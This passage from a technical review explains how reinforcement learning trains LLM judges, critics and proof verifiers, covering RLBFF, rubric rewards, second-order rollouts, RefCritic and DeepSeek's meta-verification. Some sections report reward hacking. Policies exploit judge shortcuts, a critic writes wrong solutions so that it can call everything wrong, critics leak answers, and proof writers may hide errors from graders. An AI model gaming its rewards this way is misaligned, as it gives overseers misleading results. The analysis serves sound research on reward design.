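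*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) found a similar decay with another method, which repeatedly revises a judge based on its mistakes. On one of three criteria, revisions based only on wrong labels sharply reduced the judge's agreement with human reasons and its specificity (its ability to avoid false alarms).

### Effects on accuracy and on trained policies

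The combined reward also improved the verdicts of the Qwen team's judge. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can spot small differences in quality without being misled by style, and JudgeBench has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Judge | Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Combined reward | 86.7% | 79.1% |
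| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Combined reward | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The gains are 2 to 3 points on RM-Bench and 6 to 9 on JudgeBench, compared with 1.9 points for RM-NLHF, although the benchmarks and base models differ. No other judge in the team's comparison scored higher overall than their larger one. But they took the other judges' scores from earlier papers, and JudgeBench scores vary between papers, so this comparison is less reliable than the one with outcome-only training. For example, RM-R1 has 78.8% in the Qwen team's table and 66.0% in *RLBFF*, perhaps because the two papers score verdicts differently when swapping the order of the answers changes them.

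Wang, Liu and colleagues then used the larger judges to train policies, and tested the policies on Arena-Hard-V2.0. On creative writing, the policy trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1% and the one trained with the outcome-only judge scored 62.0%, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, but the intervals overlap (19.6% to 23.4% and 17.5% to 20.9%), so the difference could be due to chance. The team thinks creative requests benefit more because they often contain constraints that are easy to overlook, such as word limits.

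A policy learns from the judge's verdicts, not its reasons, so bad reasons should matter only if they lead to bad verdicts on the policy's own answers. This is likely when a judge relies on a shortcut, because the policy can learn to exploit it. For instance, if a judge favors bulleted lists, the policy will write more of them until they no longer indicate a better answer.

The experiments by Lai and colleagues support this. They compared two judges that were equally accurate on three benchmarks, an untrained Qwen3-14B and the *Reward Reasoning Model*. The *Reward Reasoning Model* gave flawed reasons much more often (for 59.0% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B). A policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving, but when the *Reward Reasoning Model* was the judge, the policy's performance collapsed even as its reward rose.

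They also used their own judges to train policies and averaged the results over eight benchmarks.

| Judge used to train the policy | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Trained on outcomes | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Trained with R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Training on outcomes made the smaller judge at least as accurate on all three judging benchmarks, but slightly worse at training a policy. The differences are small, and another training run might change their order. R-Align was about two points ahead at both sizes, though its HelpSteer3 verdicts were less than one point more accurate than the outcome-trained judges' verdicts.

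### Turning comments into yes-or-no questions

A checklist shows the trainer which faults people found, but the judge must find them on its own. RLBFF (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), which Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA published in September 2025, instead gives the judge one answer and a named principle to check it against, such as "clarity". The judge then outputs yes or no.

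The labels come from comments of 50 to 250 words in the HelpSteer3 collection. A language model lists the principles each comment mentions and records whether the annotator thought the answer satisfied each one. For example, one annotator wrote that an answer follows the user's requirements but could use more comments in its code. This becomes "follows the user's requirements: yes" and "includes inline comments: no". The model has to quote the words that support each label. The team discards quotations that don't appear in the comment and principles that the answer only partly satisfies.

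Filtering for agreement between annotators left 33,000 labels covering 1,414 principles. Three volunteers checked 126 of the labels, and the majority agreed with the original 88.9% of the time.

The team tested the idea on models that answer at once, without writing out any reasoning.

| Training labels | Principle given in the test | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between two answers (Bradley–Terry) | None | 78.5% | 68.9% |
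| One principle, "helpfulness" | Helpfulness | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Many principles | Always "accuracy of information" | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Many principles | Chosen for each category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Training on many principles instead of one helped on RM-Bench, even when the test used only a single principle, but it did not help on JudgeBench. The advantage on JudgeBench came from choosing a principle for each category of question, which gives the model a hint that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't get. The principle chosen for JudgeBench's reasoning questions was "ethical compliance", which has little to do with logic puzzles. The developers may have picked it because it scored well, in which case the result overstates how well the model would do on new kinds of question.

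A 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons before answering did better on these two benchmarks than the 70-billion-parameter model that answers at once, scoring 86.2% and 81.4%. It did worse on a new test of qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition, scoring 83.8% compared with the larger model's 91.6%. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness.

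They also used the reasoning judge to train a policy, whose score on Arena-Hard-V2.0 rose from 44.0% to 55.6%. With the Bradley–Terry model, it rose to only 47.5%. Besides their labels, the two reward models differ in their base models and only one of them reasons, so the principles may explain only part of the difference in scores.

The reward in that experiment was the logarithm of the judge's probability for "yes" minus the logarithm of its probability for "no", rather than 1 for yes and 0 for no. An answer with a 90% chance of "yes" gets 2.2, and one with a 99% chance gets 4.6. GRPO can therefore still learn from a group in which every answer satisfies the principle.

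### Why several guessable questions are better than one

A judge can guess the answer to any one yes-or-no question, but it is unlikely to guess a long series of them correctly. Suppose a judge must answer n independent questions about the same response, and the correct answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. A judge that guesses still gets half of them right on average, but the fraction it gets right varies less as n grows.

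| Questions | Average score from guessing | Standard deviation | Chance of guessing all correctly | Most information the labels can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 points | 50% | 1 bit |
| 5 | 50% | 22 points | 3% | 5 bits |
| 20 | 50% | 11 points | 0.0001% | 20 bits |

If the reward is the share of correct answers, the average gap between perfect judging and guessing is 0.5, however many questions there are. But that gap is one standard deviation of the guesser's score with one question and about 4.5 with twenty, so the trainer can tell the two apart from far fewer rollouts when there are more questions. If the judge must get every question right to earn anything, the average gap grows from 0.5 with one question to 0.97 with five. However, a weak judge might then rarely earn a reward, because even four correct answers out of five get no credit.

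Real questions are less informative than this. In RLBFF, 64.6% of the labels were "yes" before the agreement filter. At that rate, a judge that always says yes would get all five independent questions right 11% of the time rather than 3%. The questions also overlap, since a clear answer is often accurate and complete as well. If a judge could answer all five from one overall impression, the five labels would carry hardly more information than one.

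RLBFF itself makes little use of this advantage. Its filters left an average of only 1.27 principles per comment, and each one is a separate training example with a single yes-or-no label. It probably benefits more from naming the principle. A judge that prefers long answers can do well on overall preferences, but it will do badly if it has to judge some answers on completeness and others on conciseness.

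### Reward models trained on rubrics

Much of the work in 2026 uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular request. A judge scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the scores, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes. This makes the policy's reward more detailed, but not necessarily the judge's own training.

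*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the judge on every criterion. Several stronger models mark each answer, and the median mark for each criterion becomes the label, so one answer provides many labels. The judge's reward is its average success over all the criteria. Like an outcome reward, this doesn't score the judge's written reasoning, but the judge has to get many marks right instead of a single verdict.

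Other methods still depend on a single preference label. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both when the final preference is correct. A poor rubric that happens to lead to the right choice therefore gets the same reward as a good one. *C2* (2026) also has the judge label a given rubric as helpful or misleading. Guessing gets both the label and the preference right a quarter of the time. After training, when the judge labels a rubric misleading, it judges the answers without it.

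In *CDRRM* (2026), the judge instead learns by imitating explanations that a stronger model writes using a rubric. That stage doesn't reward the verdict, so the judge can't gain by guessing, but it may copy the stronger model's mistakes.

All these methods need good criteria, since more detailed labels are of little use if they cover the wrong things. Language models don't always write good criteria. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people judging 100 pairs of answers chose the right answer 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61.0% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy as a judge fell from 83.0% to 54.0%, close to guessing, with the same change in rubrics.

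Adding more criteria can also cause problems when a policy is trained on the judge's scores, because the policy can collect points on individual items without giving a better answer overall. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tries to prevent this by merging rubrics of 20 to 30 items into two to five broader dimensions, each with one yes-or-no verdict, though this leaves fewer labels per answer.

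## Rewarding a critique when it helps correct the answer

A checklist of human reasons can only be made if people have written comments. Developers rarely have comments on mathematics solutions, but they do have an answer key, which they can use to test a critique instead. They give the critique to a model, the reviser, which rewrites the solution. The critique earns a reward if the new answer matches the key. A critique that finds the real mistake should lead to a correct answer more often than one that objects to a valid step.

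An early version of the idea, in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), needed no answer key. For each critique, the reviser wrote five new versions of the answer, and the critique's reward was the share that another language model preferred to the original. This extends the method to dialogue and summaries, but the reward is only as reliable as that model's preferences.

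### Second-order rollouts

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, train one model both to solve problems and to judge solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning samples several solutions to a question, which they call a first-order rollout. They then pick some of those solutions and sample several critiques of each, which they call a second-order rollout. Training already produces the solutions, so the critiques need no new data.

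Each critique ends with a verdict on whether the solution is right or wrong. In the main experiments, the critique's reward depends only on this verdict and is 0.7 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. A correct solution receives 1. GRPO's normalization would usually cancel the difference between 0.7 and 1, but Yang and colleagues pool solutions and critiques when they calculate advantages, so the difference can affect training.

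The models first imitated 1,339 critiques by GPT-5, then trained on 16,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Model | Solving: imitation only | Solving: critiques only | Solving: solutions only | Solving: both | Verdicts: critiques only | Verdicts: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.1% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 33.9% | 57.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.3% | 21.7% | 40.4% | 43.2% | 63.4% | 65.6% |
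| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 48.3% | 56.7% | 59.3% | 73.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.3% | 20.1% | 37.9% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 43.4% | 53.8% | 56.0% | 70.9% | 74.9% |

Training on both solutions and critiques raised solving accuracy by 2 to 3 points over training on solutions alone, for all five models. Training on critiques alone also raised every model's solving accuracy, by 5 to 8 points, even though the only feedback was a binary label. Llama and Mistral improved too, so these gains are less likely to be the kind that random rewards can produce in Qwen models.

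The comparison is slightly unfair to ordinary training. The runs used the same questions, but joint training adds critiques to every step, and Yang and colleagues report that it converges more slowly. A solutions-only run with the same amount of computation might close some of the gap. Work on code generation gives some support for joint training. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. It solved up to 8.7% more problems on the first attempt than a model trained only to write programs.

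Half the solutions in the verdict tests are right, so guessing scores 50%. The smallest model's score is not much higher. The tests also don't measure whether the reasons behind a verdict are sound.

### Keeping right and wrong solutions in balance

A judge that marks solutions one at a time can often be correct without reading them. Early in training, only about 10% of the 7B model's solutions were right, so a judge that called everything wrong would have been correct 90% of the time. The share of right solutions later rose to about 45%, so "wrong" was still the better guess.

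Yang and colleagues remove this advantage with a filter. If a question's solutions are all right or all wrong, the filter discards them. Otherwise it keeps one right solution and one wrong one, chosen at random. They also tried keeping the imbalance and changing the reward instead. If m is the share of right solutions, a correct verdict earns 0.35/m on a right solution and 0.35/(1 − m) on a wrong one. At m = 0.1 these rewards are 3.5 and 0.39, and a judge that always gives the same verdict averages 0.35 whichever verdict it picks.

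| Solutions given to the 7B judge | Solving | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 57.3% | 74.9% |
| Random sample, rewards reweighted | 58.0% | 77.4% |
| One right and one wrong per question | 59.3% | 78.6% |

Without balancing, the critiques barely improved the model's problem solving over training on solutions alone, which reached 56.7%. The filter also removes questions that are far too easy or too hard, so balance may not explain its whole effect. Reweighting, which does not change which questions are used, accounts for 2.5 of the 3.7 points that the filter added to verdict accuracy.

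*Critique to Verify* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a judge trained on unbalanced data soon tended to call every solution wrong. Sampling right and wrong solutions in equal numbers solved the problem.

### Adding a reward for successful revisions

With a balanced set, lucky verdicts still earn full marks. To tell them apart from sound ones, Yang and colleagues have the model revise the solution n times using the critique, count the k revisions that are right, and add a second reward:

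- 0.7 × k/n if the critique called the solution wrong
- 0.1 × k/n if the critique called it right

Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5. A solution adds the 50 multiples of 2 to the 20 multiples of 5 and answers 70. The correct answer is 60, because the solution counts the ten multiples of 10 twice. One critique points out the double counting, and another wrongly objects that there are only 19 multiples of 5. Both conclude that the solution is wrong, so both earn the 0.7 for the verdict. A third critique finds no fault. The success rates below are invented for illustration.

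| Critique | Verdict | Correct revisions | Verdict reward | Revision reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the double counting | Wrong | 6 of 8 | 0.7 | 0.525 | 1.225 |
| Miscounts the multiples of 5 | Wrong | 2 of 8 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.875 |
| Finds no fault | Right | 1 of 8 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

The lucky critique still earns some reward, because a reviser that reworks the problem may correct the double counting without help. But the lucky critique now earns less than the sound one.

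Revisions take a lot of compute, so Yang and colleagues used only one per critique. A critique that correctly judges an answer wrong then scores either 0.7 or 1.4. At the success rates in the table, the sound critique would score higher than the lucky one 56% of the time, tie 38% of the time and score lower 6% of the time. This signal is noisy but favors the sound critique, whereas the verdict reward gives both the same score. Yang and colleagues report that the single revision improved both solving and verdicts, with and without joint training. They plot these results but don't give the values, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

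The formula gives 0.7 × k/n to any critique that calls a solution wrong, even if the solution is right. The paper does not discuss this weakness. If the reviser keeps the right answer despite a false alarm, the critique receives 0.7, nearly as much as the 0.8 for correctly approving the solution. Suppose the reviser keeps a right answer 90% of the time after a false alarm, repairs a wrong one 30% of the time after a correct warning, and never changes an approved answer. A judge that maximizes its average reward should then approve a solution only if it is at least 84% sure that the solution is right. With the verdict reward alone, the threshold is 50%.

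### A model that wrote wrong solutions

Yang and colleagues compared judges given static solutions, a fixed set collected before training, with judges given dynamic solutions, which the model produces as it trains and which therefore contain its current mistakes. The most striking failure in these experiments came from training on critiques alone with dynamic solutions.

Dynamic solutions worked better than static ones when the model trained on both tasks, but much worse when it trained only on critiques. Yang and colleagues say that with critique-only training, the model deliberately wrote wrong solutions, then labelled every solution wrong. Getting a competition problem wrong is easier than solving it, and when every solution is wrong, the model can earn the verdict reward every time without checking anything.

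Two changes prevent this. One is to use static solutions, so the model cannot influence what it will judge. The other is joint training, where a model that writes a wrong solution misses out on the reward of 1 it could have earned for a right one.

"Deliberately" may be too strong. In the critique-only run, only the critiques updated the model, so it was never directly rewarded for a wrong solution. Training on critiques may instead have impaired the model's ability to solve problems, because the same weights do both jobs. More wrong solutions would have made "wrong" the correct verdict more often, which would have reinforced that verdict. The shortcut earns full reward only without the balancing filter, which would have kept half the judged solutions right. Under either explanation, a judge's reward can rise because the material has become easier to judge, and this can't be detected from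 its training reward alone.

### Why the verdict needs its own reward

If successful revisions reveal good critiques, the trainer might drop the verdict reward altogether. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested this with a separate judge and a reviser that stayed fixed during training. They tried three rewards on grade-school mathematics problems:

- 1 if the revised answer is right, otherwise 0
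- the change in correctness, which is +1 for a repaired answer, −1 for a spoiled one and 0 otherwise
- 1 for a repaired answer, 0.2 for a right answer that stays right, and 0 if the final answer is wrong

The first two rewards made the judge too conservative. It encouraged the reviser to leave answers alone, which protected right answers but corrected few wrong ones. The reward that favored repairs made the judge too aggressive. The reviser then corrected more wrong answers, but the judge failed to stop it from changing right answers to wrong ones. Under all three rewards, the judge got better at recognizing one kind of solution and worse at recognizing the other.

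The arithmetic helps explain the pattern. The first two rewards differ only by the correctness of the original answer, which is the same for every critique of that answer, so on average they push the judge in the same direction. In the last reward, making a right answer wrong brings a penalty of 0.2, while correcting a wrong one earns 1, so unnecessary complaints are penalized only lightly.

Xi and colleagues' remedy is to train the judge in two stages. In stage 1, the judge gets a reward only for correct verdicts. In stage 2, it gets 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving away from the stage 1 judge. The table shows results for a judge with 3 billion parameters. MATH consists of competition problems, and AQuA consists of multiple-choice questions.

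| Training | MATH: answers after revision | MATH: verdicts | AQuA: answers after revision | AQuA: verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 36.9% | – | 50.0% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 46.5% | 62.0% |
| Revision reward only (an earlier method, CTRL) | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.5% | 62.2% |
| Stage 1 only | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Stage 1, then revision reward only | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
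| Stage 2 only | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |

Switching from stage 1 to the revision reward alone lowered verdict accuracy by 6.6 points on AQuA but only 1.0 on MATH. On MATH, stage 2 alone did nearly as well as both stages together, so keeping a reward for the verdict seems to matter more than the order of training.

The two-stage judge also wrote more useful critiques. When Xi and colleagues used the answer key instead of the judges' verdicts to choose which solutions to revise, its critiques still led to more correct answers than those of the other judges.

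### RefCritic's combined reward

An accurate verdict does not guarantee a useful critique. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to imitate a stronger model. Its verdict accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but when a reviser used its critiques, the share of correct answers rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. They found that the judge often reached correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning, and that its advice was too vague to act on.

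They then trained it with this reward:

reward = verdict reward + λ × share of eight revisions that are right

The verdict reward is 1 or 0. The revision part counts only when the original solution is wrong and the judge labels it wrong, so false alarms no longer earn a reward. The formula still somewhat favors a "wrong" verdict when the judge is unsure. With λ = 1 and a 30% chance of repairing a wrong solution, the judge should approve a solution if it is at least 57% likely to be correct, compared with 84% under Yang and colleagues' formula.

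To save computation, Tang and colleagues set λ to 0 for the first 600 steps, which therefore need no revisions, and to 1 for the next 300. The table gives the share of correct answers after one round of critique and revision.

| Training of the judge | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Verdict reward, continued | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
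| Verdict reward, then combined reward | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points over the "continued" row, which is the important comparison because longer training alone would have brought some improvement. Most of the progress since imitation came from the verdict reward, so a two-way label did teach the judge to write more helpful critiques.

The revision reward helped less with a judge built on a stronger reasoning model. Adding it changed the results by +1.2 points on AIME 2025, −0.7 on AIME 2024 and −0.1 on OlympiadBench. These figures include any benefit from the extra steps. That reviser already solved about half to three-quarters of the problems alone, so a critique had less to add.

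### Whether the critique caused the correction

A reviser can improve an answer for reasons that have nothing to do with the critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured this in writing tasks by varying only the feedback and keeping the first drafts, reviser and scoring the same. Revision raised the average score by 0.97 points with no critique, 1.01 with a generic critique and 0.55 with a critique written for a different draft. With a critique of the draft being revised, the score rose by 2.78 points. About a third of that 2.78-point gain therefore came from having a second attempt.

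A good critique can also go unrewarded because a weak reviser fails to carry it out. Kim and colleagues gave the same critiques to smaller and larger revisers, and the larger ones followed them more closely and improved their drafts more. Larger judges wrote critiques that another model rated higher, but on average these helped a given reviser little more than smaller judges' critiques did.

GRPO limits the undeserved credit a critique gets when the reviser could have fixed the solution alone, provided the trainer compares critiques of the same solution and uses the same reviser for all of them. The reviser's own ability then raises every critique's average reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes this effect. The rewards still depend on luck in individual revisions, considerably so when each critique gets only one revision.

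Kim and colleagues go further by having a language model read the draft, critique and revision together and score them on whether the critique identified a real weakness, the reviser followed it and that aspect improved. A judge trained on this score raised drafts by 2.78 points, compared with 2.11 for one rewarded only for better revisions. The method suits writing, which has no answer key, but it again relies on a model's assessment of the critique.

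Critiques from weak models show how much the reviser can contribute. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small model that solved 40% of 60 AIME problems criticized the solutions of a larger model that solved 71.7%. After revising its solutions, the larger model solved 75.0%, a gain of two problems. Jin and colleagues argue that a critic only needs to point in a useful direction, since the stronger model can supply the knowledge.

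Their other results suggest that almost any critique could prompt some of these corrections. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, they counted a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The strong model solved 77.8% of tasks alone and 90.8% when it revised each answer using a critique of that answer. It still solved 88.0% when they reused a critique that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, where such a critique existed. The experiment did not include revision without a critique, so much of the gain may come from the extra attempt. On difficult science questions, however, bad critiques lowered the share solved within four attempts from 74.8% to 68.2%.

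For this reason, Jin and colleagues select a critique for training only if it leads to a correct revision and also passes a check that it is relevant and useful. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains judges for software agents, compares second attempts guided by a critique with second attempts made without one. The guided attempts improved more.

Rewarding critiques for successful revisions can also teach a judge to solve problems instead of finding faults. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) reports that, in mathematics, a judge rewarded this way increasingly wrote out complete solutions for the reviser to copy, starting after a few hundred training steps. A complete, correct solution works in nearly every revision, so it gets the largest advantage. Tang and colleagues guarded against this behavior by filtering the examples that their judge first imitated,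 removing critiques that might give away the solution.

### Solutions that were right from the start

The revision test is a weak measure of a critique's quality when the original solution is already right. Suppose the solution had correctly answered 60. One judge approves it after checking that the multiples of 10 count only once, and another approves it because the layout is clear. The reviser has no reason to change the answer in either case, so both critiques get 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 under Yang and colleagues' formula. RefCritic gives each critique 1 for the verdict and nothing more.

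*ReCrit* (2026) addresses a related problem in training the model that receives criticism. A final answer can be right because it was right all along or because the model repaired it, but only a repair shows that the model used the criticism well. *ReCrit* therefore gives a different reward for each of the four combinations of right and wrong before and after revision. This separates repairs from answers that stayed right, but it does not separate careful approvals from careless ones, because both belong to the same combination.

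When a solution is already right, revising it can reveal a harmful critique, because a false complaint may persuade the reviser to make the solution wrong. Revision cannot show, however, whether a critique that approves the solution does so for good reasons. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm, treats feedback that brings no visible improvement as neutral. This avoids rewarding needless advice but provides no information about the reasons for approval.

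The blind spot is large because half the solutions in a balanced training set are correct. On that half, the judge still learns from little more than a right-or-wrong label. To test why the judge approved a solution, the trainer has to examine the critique itself, for example by comparing it with a human's. When a judge reports specific errors, the trainer can also check directly whether they are real.

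## Checking the errors that a proof grader reports

A proof problem usually states the conclusion to be proved. If the task is to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, good and bad attempts all end with the same sentence, so comparing that sentence with an answer key can't tell them apart. A proof is correct only if every step follows from what comes before it.

Training on problems with final answers doesn't teach a model to check proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious flaws. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used an outcome reward to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. Its accuracy on problems held back from training rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but the share of proofs in which it judged every step correctly barely changed, from 48.2% to 48.3%.

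### A verifier with three grades

Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a judge to grade proofs without a reference solution. They call it a verifier. It writes a report on the faults it finds, then gives one of three scores:

- 1 if the proof is complete and justifies every step
- 0.5 if the argument is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 if the proof has a fatal error or a critical gap

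For training data, they collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them several times, and mathematicians scored a random sample. The verifier's reward depends on how close its score comes to the expert's:

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A report in the wrong format earns nothing. This is still an outcome reward, since it ignores the faults in the report.

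This formula gives partial credit for near misses, so adding a third grade doesn't necessarily make guessing harder. The table shows the reward a verifier gets without reading the proof.

| Strategy | Expert gives 0 | Expert gives 0.5 | Expert gives 1 | Average if all three are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
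| Random | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.56 |

A grader that always answers 0.5 earns at least half the maximum reward, whatever the mix of proofs. Perfect grading therefore beats this strategy by at most 0.5, the same margin by which it beats coin flips with a two-way label, and by only 0.33 when the grades are equally common. Rewarding only exact matches would widen the 0.33 gap to 0.67, but calling a worthless proof perfect would then be penalized no more than missing by one grade.

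The formula also encourages hedging. To maximize its expected reward, a verifier should answer 0.5 unless it is more than 50% sure of one of the other scores. A score of 0.5 needs some minor fault to justify it, so hedging may lead the verifier to report faults that don't exist.

### Right scores for invented errors

The verifier can invent an error in a flawed proof without losing reward, which Shao and colleagues call a "critical vulnerability" of their first verifier. Inventing an error in a sound proof normally reduces the verifier's reward, because the error has to lower the proof's score.

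A proof in the test set of *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen. The task was to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. A language model proved that a shortest curve would need constant curvature and so would have to be a circle. It then declared the circle the shortest, without showing that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number, because squaring any larger number gives a still larger one, so only 1 could be the largest. An expert marked this gap as fatal and also noted a harmless mix-up over a sign in an earlier step. A verifier that missed the gap, objected to a correct calculation and gave the proof 0 would get full reward.

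Proof graders often reject a flawed proof but name the wrong error. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to name the first faulty step in a proof or say that there was none. On 350 olympiad proofs, it judged validity correctly 88.29% of the time, but its full answer was right only 72.29% of the time. The difference is 56 flawed proofs that it rejected while pointing to the wrong step. It did the same on 24 of 200 university-level proofs. In some of these cases, it may have pointed to a real error later in the proof rather than invented one.

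A grader can even score well without any mathematics. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) tests a simple rule on a public set of graded proofs. The rule rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise accepts it only if the text contains three dashes in a row. It graded 65.07% of the proofs correctly, more than GPT-4.1 did. The rule works because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which write more of the correct proofs, use dashes to separate sections.

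Mahdavi and colleagues then trained a judge on proofs from the same collection, with a right-or-wrong reward, and tested it on solutions to problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions had right answers. The judge approved 67% of those before training and only 17% after. The share of its approvals that had right answers rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. Training had made the judge much stricter but not noticeably better at telling right from wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it had mostly learned to notice matters of style, such as missing justifications.

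### Meta-verification

DeepSeek's solution was to have a second model check the verifier's report, which Shao and colleagues call meta-verification. It works as follows:

1. The team trains a first verifier with the score reward alone.
2. Mathematicians read its reports and rate each one 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults exist and justify the score.
3. The team trains a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. Its reward has the same form as the verifier's.
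4. The team continues training the verifier and multiplies its score reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

A report is rated 0 if all the errors it lists are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It is also rated 0.5 if the errors are real but the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't fit them. Otherwise it is rated 1. A report that lists no errors passes even if the proof has obvious ones, so meta-verification can catch invented errors but not missed ones.

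Under these rules, with an expert score of 0 and an accurate meta-verifier, reports on the circle proof would earn the following rewards.

| Report | Verifier's score | Score reward | Rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the missing existence proof | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds it, but also objects to a correct step | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Objects only to a correct step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions only the sign mix-up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
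| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A grader that always answers 0.5 and invents a fault now gets no reward. A grader that doesn't read the proofs does best by approving them all, which still gives it an average reward of 0.5 if the three grades are equally common.

The multiplication therefore favors leniency. Suppose every proof is either perfect or fatally flawed, and the verifier can name the real error in half of the flawed ones. To maximize its reward, it should reject a proof only when it is at least 67% sure that the proof is flawed, compared with 50% under the score reward alone.

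After the new training, the average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. An average of 0.85 means that between 15% and 30% of the reports were flawed, depending on how many got 0 and how many got 0.5. At 0.96, the range is 4% to 8%. These ratings come from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them, so some improvement was to be expected. Separate ratings by mathematicians would have been stronger evidence.

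The accuracy of the verifier's scores did not change, so better reports evidently didn't lead to better verdicts here, unlike in the Qwen team's experiments with checklists of human reasons. The steady accuracy also makes a large shift toward leniency unlikely, though the verifier could have raised fewer false alarms while missing more errors.

### Training a model to write proofs

Shao and colleagues built the verifier mainly to train a proof writer, whose reward is the verifier's score. They found that when the writer had to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore added the self-assessment to the reward:

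reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score × rating of the self-assessment)

A writer with a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it describes the faults accurately and 0 if it claims success. If the proof has minor errors, the writer gets 0.62 for describing them accurately and 0.50 for claiming success. It gets 1 for a perfect proof that it recognizes as perfect, so fixing an error raises the reward much more than admitting it does.

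The writer may learn to hide errors from the verifier instead of avoiding them. *QED-Nano* (2026) used a similar setup, with a language model grading a small proof writer during training. People who read a sample of the finished model's proofs found no clear signs that it was exploiting the grader.

DeepSeek's finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results are weak evidence about the effect of meta-verification, because Shao and colleagues did not train a matching model without it and the competition runs used a very large amount of computation. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 reports on each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

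### Replacing experts with more checking

As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and so do mathematicians with the time to label them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labels:

1. The verifier writes many separate reports on each new proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks every report that lists faults several times, and the report counts if most of the checks confirm it.
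3. If enough confirmed reports give the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no fault survives in any report, the label is 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

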